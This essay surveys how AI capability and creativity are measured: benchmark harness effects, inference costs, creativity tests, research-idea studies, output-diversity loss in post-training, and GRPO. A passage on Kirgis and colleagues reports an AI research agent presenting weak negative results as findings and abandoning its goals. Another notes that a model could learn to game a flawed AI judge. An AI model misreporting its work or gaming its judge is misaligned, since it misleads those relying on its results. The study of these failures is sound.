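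TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness is still large, but it is about 55 points rather than 92.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already objected to the official harness in July. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but its objection is good, because a player that keeps forgetting its plans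 will do badly at learning a game. ARC Prize now publishes both a Standard score, which uses a common interface to compare companies' models fairly, and a Provider Adapter score, which better predicts what a customer with the same features will get.

### What a solved task costs

The price of a solved task depends on how many tasks the buyer wants solved. In the data of Brown and colleagues, one DeepSeek attempt at a software fault cost $0.0072. The price per fixed fault was about 5 cents with one attempt at each fault, 12 cents with five attempts, and $3.21 with 250. These figures assume the buyer pays for every attempt; stopping at the first success would be cheaper. A single attempt with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, fixed 24% of the faults at 54 cents per fix. Five DeepSeek attempts fixed more of the faults at a lower price per fix.

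Prices also change quickly, and researchers disagree about how quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens used by the price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute about a threefold annual fall to better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75 for that annual factor. But the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

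*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall, about 40% a year (1.7-fold). Its index covers text and code models on sale between January 2025 and July 2026 and adjusts the listed price per token for each model's capability. The fall came entirely from more capable models entering at prices close to those of older ones. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, also included a result for the price of a completed task. Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data could not show whether that price had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had applied them to every earlier month.

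Most of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest ways to reach a given score, as a buyer who switches models freely would, while Zhu's main index covers models across the market. A price per token also leaves out how many tokens a task takes. In an example from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and only 5 million that December, with a newer model. Token use fell almost ninefold, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is roughly fivefold over a year. Epoch AI has since estimated that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, and Zhu notes that the withdrawn data covered too few of the cheapest models to test this estimate.

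Zhu's figure also depends on the spacing of the capability scale, because two scales can rank models in the same order but give different estimates of how much a buyer gains by upgrading. Removing six benchmarks that models may have seen in training left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but under one treatment of measurement error it cut the estimated annual fall in price from about 59% to 32%.

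Researchers also dispute how much of AI's progress comes from spending more on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on graduate-level science questions improved only about half as fast with the cost of running the test held constant. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and programming. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that the length of task models can complete has grown just as fast under spending caps of between a quarter and a thirty-second of the human cost. These findings can both be right, since they concern different tasks. Spending may also be rising only because models are doing longer jobs, for which people would charge more too.

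Human costs are just as hard to determine. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It calculates that the same amount of energy as the brain used would cost $0.00067 as electricity, about 19,000 times less. The fee is the right comparison for an employer deciding whom to pay, while the energy figure is closer to a comparison of machines with brains.

### A curve for each task

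METR (2026) proposes plotting a score as a curve against the resources used, measured in money, tokens or time. If the curve soon levels off, one score at a reasonable budget is enough. If it keeps rising, a single score mostly reflects where the tester stopped. The table shows how steep the curve was in several experiments. The figures for AlphaCode, a DeepMind program that enters coding contests, come from a passage METR quotes, and the rest come from Brown and colleagues.

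| Task and model | Attempts per problem | Score | Points gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software faults, DeepSeek, with tests | 1 to 250 | 15.9% to 56% | 17 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B, with a perfect verifier | 100 to 10,000 | 82.9% to 98.4% | 8 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B, best gain without one | 100 to 10,000 | 40.5% to 41.4% | 0.5 |
| Coding contests, AlphaCode | 1,000 to 1 million | 15% to 30% | 5 |
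| Coding contests, Gemma-2B | 1 to 10,000 | 0.02% to 7.1% | 1.8 |
| Coding contests, Pythia | 1 to 10,000 | 0% to 0% | 0 |

The same Llama model gained about 17 times as much from extra attempts when a perfect verifier chose the answer. How much the model gains from extra attempts therefore depends on the task and the verifier as well as the model. Equal gains in percentage points can also differ in value. For someone who needs a reliable system, a rise from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than a rise from 40% to 45%.

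Curves can also cross, and then the better model depends on the budget. For the same total FLOP, Brown and colleagues got higher coverage on MATH from many attempts by Llama's 8-billion-parameter model than from fewer attempts by the 70-billion one. On programming contests, the larger model almost always had higher coverage for the same FLOP. METR expects a similar crossing between AI agents and people on most tasks today, with agents ahead on small budgets and people ahead on large ones. METR suggests reporting the budget at which the curves cross, although they won't cross once agents are better at every budget.

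Jessica McFadyen and colleagues, quoted by METR, found that the gains between generations of models came mainly from solving more tasks, and solving them more reliably, rather than from efficiency. A single multiplier for "effective" computation can't describe these gains, because no amount of extra computation would have given the older model the same scores. The token limit can also determine whether a measurement is possible. The UK's AI Security Institute capped models at 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests because, without the cap, they succeeded too often for a time horizon to be calculated.

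## Defining and scoring creative performance

Extra attempts help most when a verifier can pick out the right answer. A short story or a research proposal has no single right answer, so researchers need a way to score creativity before they can test whether computing power makes machines more creative.

### New and valuable

Psychologists generally define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable. A random string of letters is almost certainly new but not valuable, and a copy of *Hamlet* is valuable but not new, so neither is creative. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) describes an experiment by Heinen and Johnson in which people responded to a noun with a verb. Random verbs scored highest for novelty and lowest for appropriateness, common verbs scored lowest for novelty and highest for appropriateness, and creative verbs fell in between.

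Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to the world. A pupil who rediscovers an old proof has had an idea that is new only to the pupil. The distinction is hard to apply to language models because outsiders usually can't check whether an idea was already in the training text.

Boden also described three kinds of creativity, which *Combinatorial Creativity* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2025) summarizes. Combinatorial creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a cook mixes ingredients in a new way. Exploratory creativity finds something new within the rules of an existing style or game. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, as Copernicus did when he put the sun at the center of the planets' orbits.

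A fixed test can score the first two kinds if the field has clear standards. For a new chess opening, a program can search a database to see whether anyone has played it, and a chess engine can estimate how good it is. Transformational creativity is much harder to score because it changes the rules on which the test is based. A harmony exam from 1850 would have failed both Arnold Schoenberg's atonal music and a careless student's work, because both broke the rules. Even a neutral test may not show the value of a new idea at first. Copernicus's system predicted the positions of the planets about as well as the one it replaced, and its advantages became clear only after others had developed it for decades.

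### Brick tests and expert judges

Most creativity tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. In psychologist J. P. Guilford's Alternative Uses Task, people have a few minutes to list uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Scorers typically count the answers and the categories they fall into, and give extra credit for uses that few other people think of. The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking add exercises such as completing an unfinished drawing or imagining the consequences of an unlikely event, and trained raters score the results.

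Researchers adapt these tests for AI models. The prompt in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) asks for "distinct, feasible uses" for a rope, in one to five words each. The researchers put each answer into the same sentence so that a model doesn't get credit for unusual formatting when a program compares the answers' meanings.

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed having experts in a field score creativity. The judges independently rate a group of products relative to one another, without being given a definition of creativity. If they agree well enough, their average rating becomes the score. Amabile had artists rate children's collages this way. The method works in any field that has experts, and they can notice merits that no formula covers. But the scores apply only within one group of products. A collage rated highest among those of ten-year-olds might be rated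 lowest among those of professionals, so the ratings can't serve as a fixed scale to plot against computing power.

### Ten unrelated words

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) is much quicker to score. People name ten nouns that are as different as possible, without using proper names or technical terms. A program usually scores the first seven valid words. It represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Words with similar uses have similar embeddings. The distance between two words is 100 × (1 − cosine), where the cosine is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The score is the average distance over all pairs of words.

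Three words make three pairs. The distances in this example are invented.

| Words | Distances between pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, hamster | 25, 40, 37 | 34 |
| cat, thimble, justice | 80, 95, 92 | 89 |

The second list scores 89 but expresses no idea about cats, thimbles or justice. A program could produce it by starting with "cat" and repeatedly adding the word in its dictionary that is farthest from those already chosen. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple program of this kind averaged 94.1, compared with 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models.

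Random words score well on the Divergent Association Task. Nakajima and colleagues drew nouns at random from WordNet, a dictionary database, and no family of models outscored these nouns at any setting. When the researchers named the test and told the models to maximize their score on it, most families scored higher than with the ordinary instructions, which suggests that the score partly reflects familiarity with the test.

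The DAT has only modest support as a measure of human creativity. Schapiro and colleagues collected correlations of 0.32 to 0.51 between DAT scores and Alternative Uses scores. They also cite two meta-analyses in which divergent thinking scores correlated with people's creative achievements at only about 0.17 and 0.22, accounting for 3–5% of the variation. These correlations are weaker than *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) suggests when it calls divergent thinking a reliable indicator of real-world achievement.

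Schapiro and colleagues gave several word tests to 55 language models and compared the results with benchmarks of creative work. Despite its weaknesses, the DAT predicted scores on all three creative writing benchmarks, even after they controlled for general ability using MMLU-Pro, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.68. A test that a trivial program can score highly on may still be informative about systems that work differently. It would probably become less informative if developers trained their models to do well on it.

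Each question in the Remote Associates Test has a single right answer, such as "ice" for the word that goes with "cream", "skate" and "water". Models that scored higher on this test also tended to score higher on creative writing, but the relationship largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for the models' general ability.

Nakajima and colleagues tried to fix the DAT by adding a cue word. Given "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash produced varied but related words, including "fragmentation", "coalition" and "inclusion". Random words no longer score well because they have to be relevant to the cue. Smaller families of models generally scored highest on this version, while more advanced ones chose more relevant but less varied words. The cue brings value back into the score, but only in the sense of relevance, since a list of ten relevant words isn't a usable idea.

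### Models compared with people

In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (2023), Chen and Ding reported that GPT-4 scored higher than 96% of people on the DAT. Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues later compared several models with about 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of participants had a higher average score than any model.

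These results show that models are good at naming unrelated words. They don't justify calling GPT-4 more creative than 96% of people, because Chen and Ding found that randomly chosen words generally scored even higher than GPT-4's. On other divergent thinking tests, some studies find that people do better and others find that models do. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* attributes these mixed results partly to differences in method, and compares models separately with more and less creative people. A further problem with the Alternative Uses Task is that the models' training text may include answers to it.

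### Research ideas before and after the work

Research proposals are a more demanding test, because experts can judge them and then test whether they work. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers in natural language processing wrote proposals, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others on the same topics. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing which ones the AI had written. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

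The same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of the proposals, in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. The researchers chose topics they knew, and each was randomly assigned an idea. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and a short paper, and could change experimental details but not the main method. A panel of 58 experts then reviewed the projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores are on a scale from 1 to 10.

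| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas lost between 1.0 and 1.8 points more than the human ones on every measure, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The AI's ideas also had lower final scores, but with only 43 projects, those differences were not statistically significant.

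Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that the method would work. Once reviewers had results, they saw that some methods barely improved on simpler ones, that comparisons were missing, and that computing costs were high. The AI also proposed work that was too expensive. One of its ideas excited reviewers because it called for native speakers of several languages to rate the results, but the researcher who carried it out used an AI judge to save money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human ratings. This happened with six of the AI's ideas and none of the human ones. Excluding those six didn't change the main conclusions.

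The study covered only ideas about how to prompt language models. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, and a newer system's scores might fall less. Scores given before and after the work were only weakly related, so a high rating for an untested idea was poor evidence that it would succeed, and this is probably true beyond this study.

More recent agents can run the experiments themselves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

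The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, at least as high as they scored for quality, clarity or significance. The agent proposed research directions much like those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, many of which the human reviewers later raised, it mostly added caveats and carried on.

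Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped. The agent didn't recognize that it needed to do more work. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, attempted one of the questions and had nearly all the same failings. Two papers are a small sample, though, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

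### Good answers from a narrow set

A score for a single answer doesn't show how much a model's answers differ from one another. In the tests by Schapiro and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had the highest average DAT score of any model, but it included the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in all 40. A list can contain ten very different words even if the next list repeats most of them. None of the word tests significantly predicted how varied a model's answers to open-ended questions were.

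The researchers also compared five models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions. The average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the average number of different words a model used across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. Some training methods reward a good answer each time it appears, which can make a model repeat it.

Repetition matters when many people use the same model. If it suggests the same excellent and unusual plot to a thousand writers, a reader who sees one of the stories may find it highly original, but an editor who receives all of them has a thousand versions of one plot. In an experiment published by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in 2024, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories about 8% higher for novelty when the writers could see up to five AI ideas than when they had no help, but the stories written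 with AI help were more similar to one another. Each writer had a reason to use the model, even though this reduced the variety available to readers.

Repetition also reduces the benefit of extra computation, because repeated sampling helps only when the attempts differ. A hundred attempts that all produce the same idea are no more likely to include a good one than a single attempt.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) makes the stronger claim that different companies' models are converging on the same answers. In its best-known example, the researchers gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

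Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and collected 750 metaphors. About 80% compared time to a river and 14% to a weaver. Others included a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. They also examined the answers that the original team had shared from 43 models. Of these answers, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving.

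The "two clusters" description was therefore wrong, but the corrected figures show even more repetition than two equal clusters would. The topic of time was also an unusually favorable example, since it produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues raise a more serious objection to the paper's wider evidence. The paper compared the similarity of answers to the same prompt with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts. But answers to the same prompt share a topic, so two soup recipes will always resemble each other more than a soup recipe resembles a tax form. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20–32% of pairs exceeded the paper's similarity threshold. The paper's own pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't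 explain all of their similarity.

Neither team gave the prompts to people, and many people would probably compare time to a river too. The fairest test would compare 50 answers from one model with answers from 50 different people, because users lose that variety if they all rely on the model. A single person answering 50 times might also become repetitive.

### Creativity scores and model size

In a 2025 experiment, Schapiro and colleagues built an artificial task to control what counted as new and useful. They trained small language models on a network of concepts joined by labeled links. Each model then had to find a path between two concepts that included certain labels and avoided others. A path scored higher for novelty if it was longer and used rarer labels. Its usefulness score was zero if it broke any rule, and otherwise rose with the number of rules it satisfied. The overall score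 was novelty multiplied by usefulness.

For example, if length and rarity have equal weight, a two-link path whose labels each have a 50% probability has a novelty of 2 − ln(0.5), or about 2.7. A four-link path whose labels each have a 5% probability has a novelty of 4 − ln(0.05), or about 7. If both follow the same rules, the second path scores 2.6 times as high, but a single forbidden label would reduce its score to zero.

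Scores rose with model size and training compute. Among models with 100 million parameters, those with about eight layers scored best. But novelty fell as the number of rules increased, even in larger models. Schapiro and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt the long-term creative potential of language models in their current form.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The largest model had only 100 million parameters, and the task was artificial. Any solver would also lose some novelty as rules are added, because each new rule excludes some paths, and the most novel path left can't be more novel than the best one before.

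Results for larger models depend on what the researchers score. Schapiro and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores on seven creativity benchmarks with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a measure of general ability. A correlation of 1 would mean that creativity scores rose exactly in line with general ability, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score lower on creativity.

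| Benchmark | What it scores | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Creative Writing | Users' preferences between pieces of writing | 0.87 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | An AI judge's comparisons of writing | 0.77 |
| Kombine | Combinations of unrelated things | 0.61 |
| Mazur Creative Writing | Short stories with required elements | 0.47 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Research ideas based on one keyword | 0.18 |
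| NoveltyBench | Good answers that differ from earlier ones | −0.32 |
| Hivemind | Variety among answers to the same prompt | −0.59 |

More capable models tended to write better individual pieces but gave less varied answers. MMLU-Pro scores are only a rough guide to training compute. Several of the creativity scores came from AI judges, which may favor the kind of writing that the judged models produce.

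*How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) reports that larger Llama models were better at designing molecules with required properties but produced more repeats. On a measure that counted only new, unrepeated molecules that met the requirements, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored higher (0.394) than the 70-billion-parameter version (0.126).

In programming, model size seems to affect some kinds of creativity more than others. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (2024) used a test that gets harder by forbidding techniques the model has already used. GPT-4 scored highest, well above smaller models. *CreativeBench* (2026) found that larger models were better at combining ideas but gained little at exploring unusual solutions. Its explanation is that further training makes routine solutions more likely, which helps with correctness but makes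 unusual solutions harder to reach. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark results alone can't confirm it.

Computation used while answering may improve creativity more than model size does. In *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025), Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters had almost identical creativity scores, 35.4 and 35.3. Models that reasoned at length before answering scored much higher than models of the same size that didn't. Long reasoning lets a model reject its first idea, but the research agents showed that it can't make up for poor judgement about which ideas to keep.

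### Does the process matter?

Anonymous review treats creativity as a property of the product. On this view, a melody is equally creative whether a person, a language model or a random program produced it. In practice, this spares judges from having to decide what a machine understands.

Others argue that whether a work is creative depends on how it was made. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to tell it to do. The philosopher Berys Gaut argues that creative people act with a purpose, understand something of what they are doing and can judge the results. Frost on a window can be new and beautiful, but few people would call the process that formed it creative. If a random program prints a million melodies and a composer chooses one, the composer seems to deserve most of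 the credit.

Conscious intention is probably too strict a requirement, because people often don't choose or understand how their ideas arise. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described ideas that "rose in crowds" and collided until two locked together. But he understood the problem well enough to recognize a useful combination, so his account is compatible with requiring judgement. Researchers can test for judgement, without settling what a system understands, by checking whether it keeps its good ideas and abandons its bad ones. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did badly at this.

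How a melody was made doesn't affect its quality for someone who needs only one, but it matters more for predicting how good the next one will be. Schapiro and colleagues point out that a model could get a high DAT score by memorizing a list of unrelated words, using a simple search program, or drawing on a general ability to connect distant ideas. All three could produce the same list, but we should expect only the general ability to help the model write a better story.

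## Training for creativity without knowing its source

People can often recognize a good new melody, proof or joke, but can rarely explain how to produce one. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that he knew how to ride a bicycle but couldn't tell anyone how he kept his balance. According to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he thought that the hunches that guide research are also hard to put into formal terms.

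A programmer can't write rules that nobody can state. For a skill such as recognizing faces, developers avoid this problem by training a program on examples labeled with the right answers. Creative work is harder to train for because the right answer doesn't exist yet.

### Campbell's answer

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed an account of creative thinking that doesn't require the thinker to know where good ideas come from. The thinker produces many variations on an idea without knowing which will work, and keeps the ones that do. Natural selection produced the eye in much the same way, without a designer. A machine built on Campbell's account would need only ways to vary and judge its ideas.

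How well this works depends on how much the judgement reveals. Suppose a program guesses a ten-letter word at random. If it learns only whether the whole word is right, it needs about 140 trillion guesses on average. If it also learns which letters are right, and keeps them, it needs about 75 guesses. An editor can't correct a bad novel letter by letter, so a program that writes novels has to start with variations far better than random ones.

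Critics of Campbell point out that people don't guess blindly. A plumber with a leaking pump, for example, checks the seals first. *The Principle of Blind Variation* replies that such expectations came from earlier trial and error. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton suggests that the dispute has lasted so long because neither side defined "blind" properly. He treats blindness as a matter of degree, describing an idea by how likely the person was to think of it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand.

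Gabora (2013) objects to the other half of Campbell's account. When Picasso was planning *Guernica*, each sketch changed the standards by which he judged the next, so the sketches never competed under a single standard. This is a good objection to the account as a description of artists. It also points to a weakness in machine training, where the standard usually stays fixed while the program learns to meet it.

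### Imitating finished works

The simplest method is to train a language model to predict finished works, such as millions of stories and poems, then have it write its own. The model learns styles and plots that nobody described as rules, including some of what Polanyi would have called tacit knowledge. But this training rewards likeness to the examples rather than quality, so each appearance of a cliché in the examples reinforces it.

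A perfect imitator of a finite collection would only reproduce the collection, so it is puzzling that trained models make anything new. Researchers have explained this in detail for diffusion models, which are one kind of image generator. A diffusion model learns to predict the original training images from copies covered in random noise. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. In theory, a model that learned this task perfectly could only produce images from its training set.

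Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace the novelty to two limits in these networks' design. Each part of the output depends only on a small surrounding area, and the network applies the same rule wherever that area is. The model can therefore put a patch of sky from one photograph beside a patch of roof from another, as long as they match where they meet. With 16 positions and ten interchangeable patches for each, it could make 10¹⁶ different images.

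Kamb and Ganguli turned the two limits into equations with one adjustable setting and used them to predict the images trained networks would produce. On four collections of small images, the equations typically accounted for 94–96% of the variation. This is very strong evidence that the theory holds for the simple networks they studied. The theory explains combinatorial creativity, in Boden's sense, but not why some combinations are better than others. It also fits less well when distant parts of an image can influence each other, as they can in most current generators.

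Researchers understand one limit on language models' creativity better than they understand its source. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues argue that learning to predict one token at a time is short-sighted when a work depends on a plan. The writer of a pun, for example, has to think of the word with two meanings first, even if it comes last in the sentence.

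One of their artificial tasks uses a network like a family tree, in which the model must name two siblings and then their parent. To invent a new example, it should choose the parent first. But during training, the siblings are already in its input when it predicts the parent, so it learns to infer the parent from them and gets little practice at planning. Models trained to predict several tokens together gave more varied and original answers. The tasks are tiny, and a large model that reasons before answering can write down a plan, so this limit may matter less in practice.

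### Rewarding what people prefer

Because imitation doesn't separate the good from the common, developers add training based on people's judgements. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits those choices according to the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

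This is the same S-curve as in Epoch's index, so if A scores one unit higher than B, raters should choose A 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers and penalizes it for straying too far from its original behavior. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Raters don't have to explain their choices, so the method can use taste that they can't put into words.

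Its weakness for creative work is that raters favor the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model, meaning one straight from pretraining, considered it more probable. The researchers describe this with the equation

reward = true value + α × log(probability under the base model)

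and estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. If raters had no preference for the familiar, α would be zero.

The effect on the trained model can be much larger than the raters' preference. When several answers are equally good, the reward is highest if the model raises their original probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α ÷ β and rescales them to add up to 100%. Here β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. The table shows the result for three invented plots of equal quality.

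| Plot | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haunted house | 60% | 78% | 97% |
| Shipwreck | 30% | 20% | 3% |
| Clock that runs backwards | 10% | 2% | 0.01% |

At γ = 5, the model almost never writes the clock story, although nobody thought it was worse. A weaker penalty increases γ, which narrows the model's output more.

The evidence for α is incomplete, because equally correct answers can still differ in other ways. If the more probable answer was also easier to read, the raters' preference for it partly reflected good judgement. The main test also used ratings of an assistant's helpfulness, not of fiction.

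Preference training isn't the only cause of narrow output, and may not be the largest. Developers usually do supervised fine-tuning first, training the model to imitate selected example answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of the open model Olmo 3 through each stage. They measured variety by how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. Changes are given as percentages of the base model's variety.

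| Version | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

In both versions that went through all three stages, the largest loss came before preference training. The Think version lost more at that stage than the other, probably because all its examples came from two other AI models. Data from Zhang and colleagues show the same pattern in another family of models, where the variety score for poems fell from 45% to 21% after the model imitated examples and then to 11% after preference training.

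A cliché in a model's writing can come from a specific set of training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Better training examples might therefore prevent some of the narrowing in what models write. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can make output more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

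A model's output can improve even as it becomes less varied. On story prompts, the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 lost about 63% of the base model's variety, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero version kept nearly all the variety, but it won only about half its comparisons because its training didn't reward good stories.

Rewarding a model with AI judges instead of human raters brings another risk. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) asked small models to compare a story with the same words in random order. Every model passed when asked which text was better. When asked which was more creative, the base models passed but all the trained ones failed, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. A writing model trained to score well with that judge could learn to produce nonsense. Nik Khah and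 Bahreini had also worried that training would make judges favor predictable stories more strongly, but they found no clear sign of it.

### Getting variety back

The simplest remedy changes only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. They reason that the most typical response to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, whereas the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes is a varied list. In creative writing, this raised a computed measure of variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

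| | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. The simplest version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models, where more elaborate versions improved it.

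Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't restore lost variety just by changing how a model generates its answers. But they tested this only by switching off the model's reasoning, which recovered almost none of the variety. After preference training, a model given Zhang and colleagues' prompt kept about 67% of the base model's variety in poems, compared with 24% with an ordinary prompt. Much of the variety was therefore still in the model, although no prompt they tried recovered all of it.

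Other remedies change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several, including one that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Another, DivPO, generates many answers to a prompt and trains the model to prefer the most unusual answer above a quality threshold over the most ordinary answer below it. Jack Lanchantin and colleagues, who developed it, reported about 75% more variety in stories with little change in quality.

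*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches a trained model to mark parts of its answer where it should write more like a base model. People rated the resulting model's stories as more creative than the ordinary trained model's in 70.3% of cases. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning in mathematics, improving results by about 4% on one set of competition problems and 5 points on another. This is evidence that variety matters beyond fiction. These studies don't establish that the best story a model can write has improved, which someone who wants one excellent story would care more about.

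### Rewarding checked success

When a program can check an answer, the reward doesn't have to depend on anyone's taste. The developer supplies problems and a verifier, and the model makes several attempts at each one. A common method, GRPO, gives each attempt an advantage, calculated as

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts then get an advantage of +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6. Nobody supplies a solution, so training can reward a method that no person has used.

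The method fails on the hardest problems. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model most needs a new approach on these problems.

Self-play avoids this difficulty in games. A program that plays against a copy of itself wins about half its games however strong it becomes, so it always has successes to learn from. AlphaGo, whose 37th move in one game astonished professional Go players, trained partly in this way. The difficulty of an unsolved mathematics problem doesn't adjust to the program's skill, so a weak program may have no successes to learn from.

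### New solutions or likelier ones

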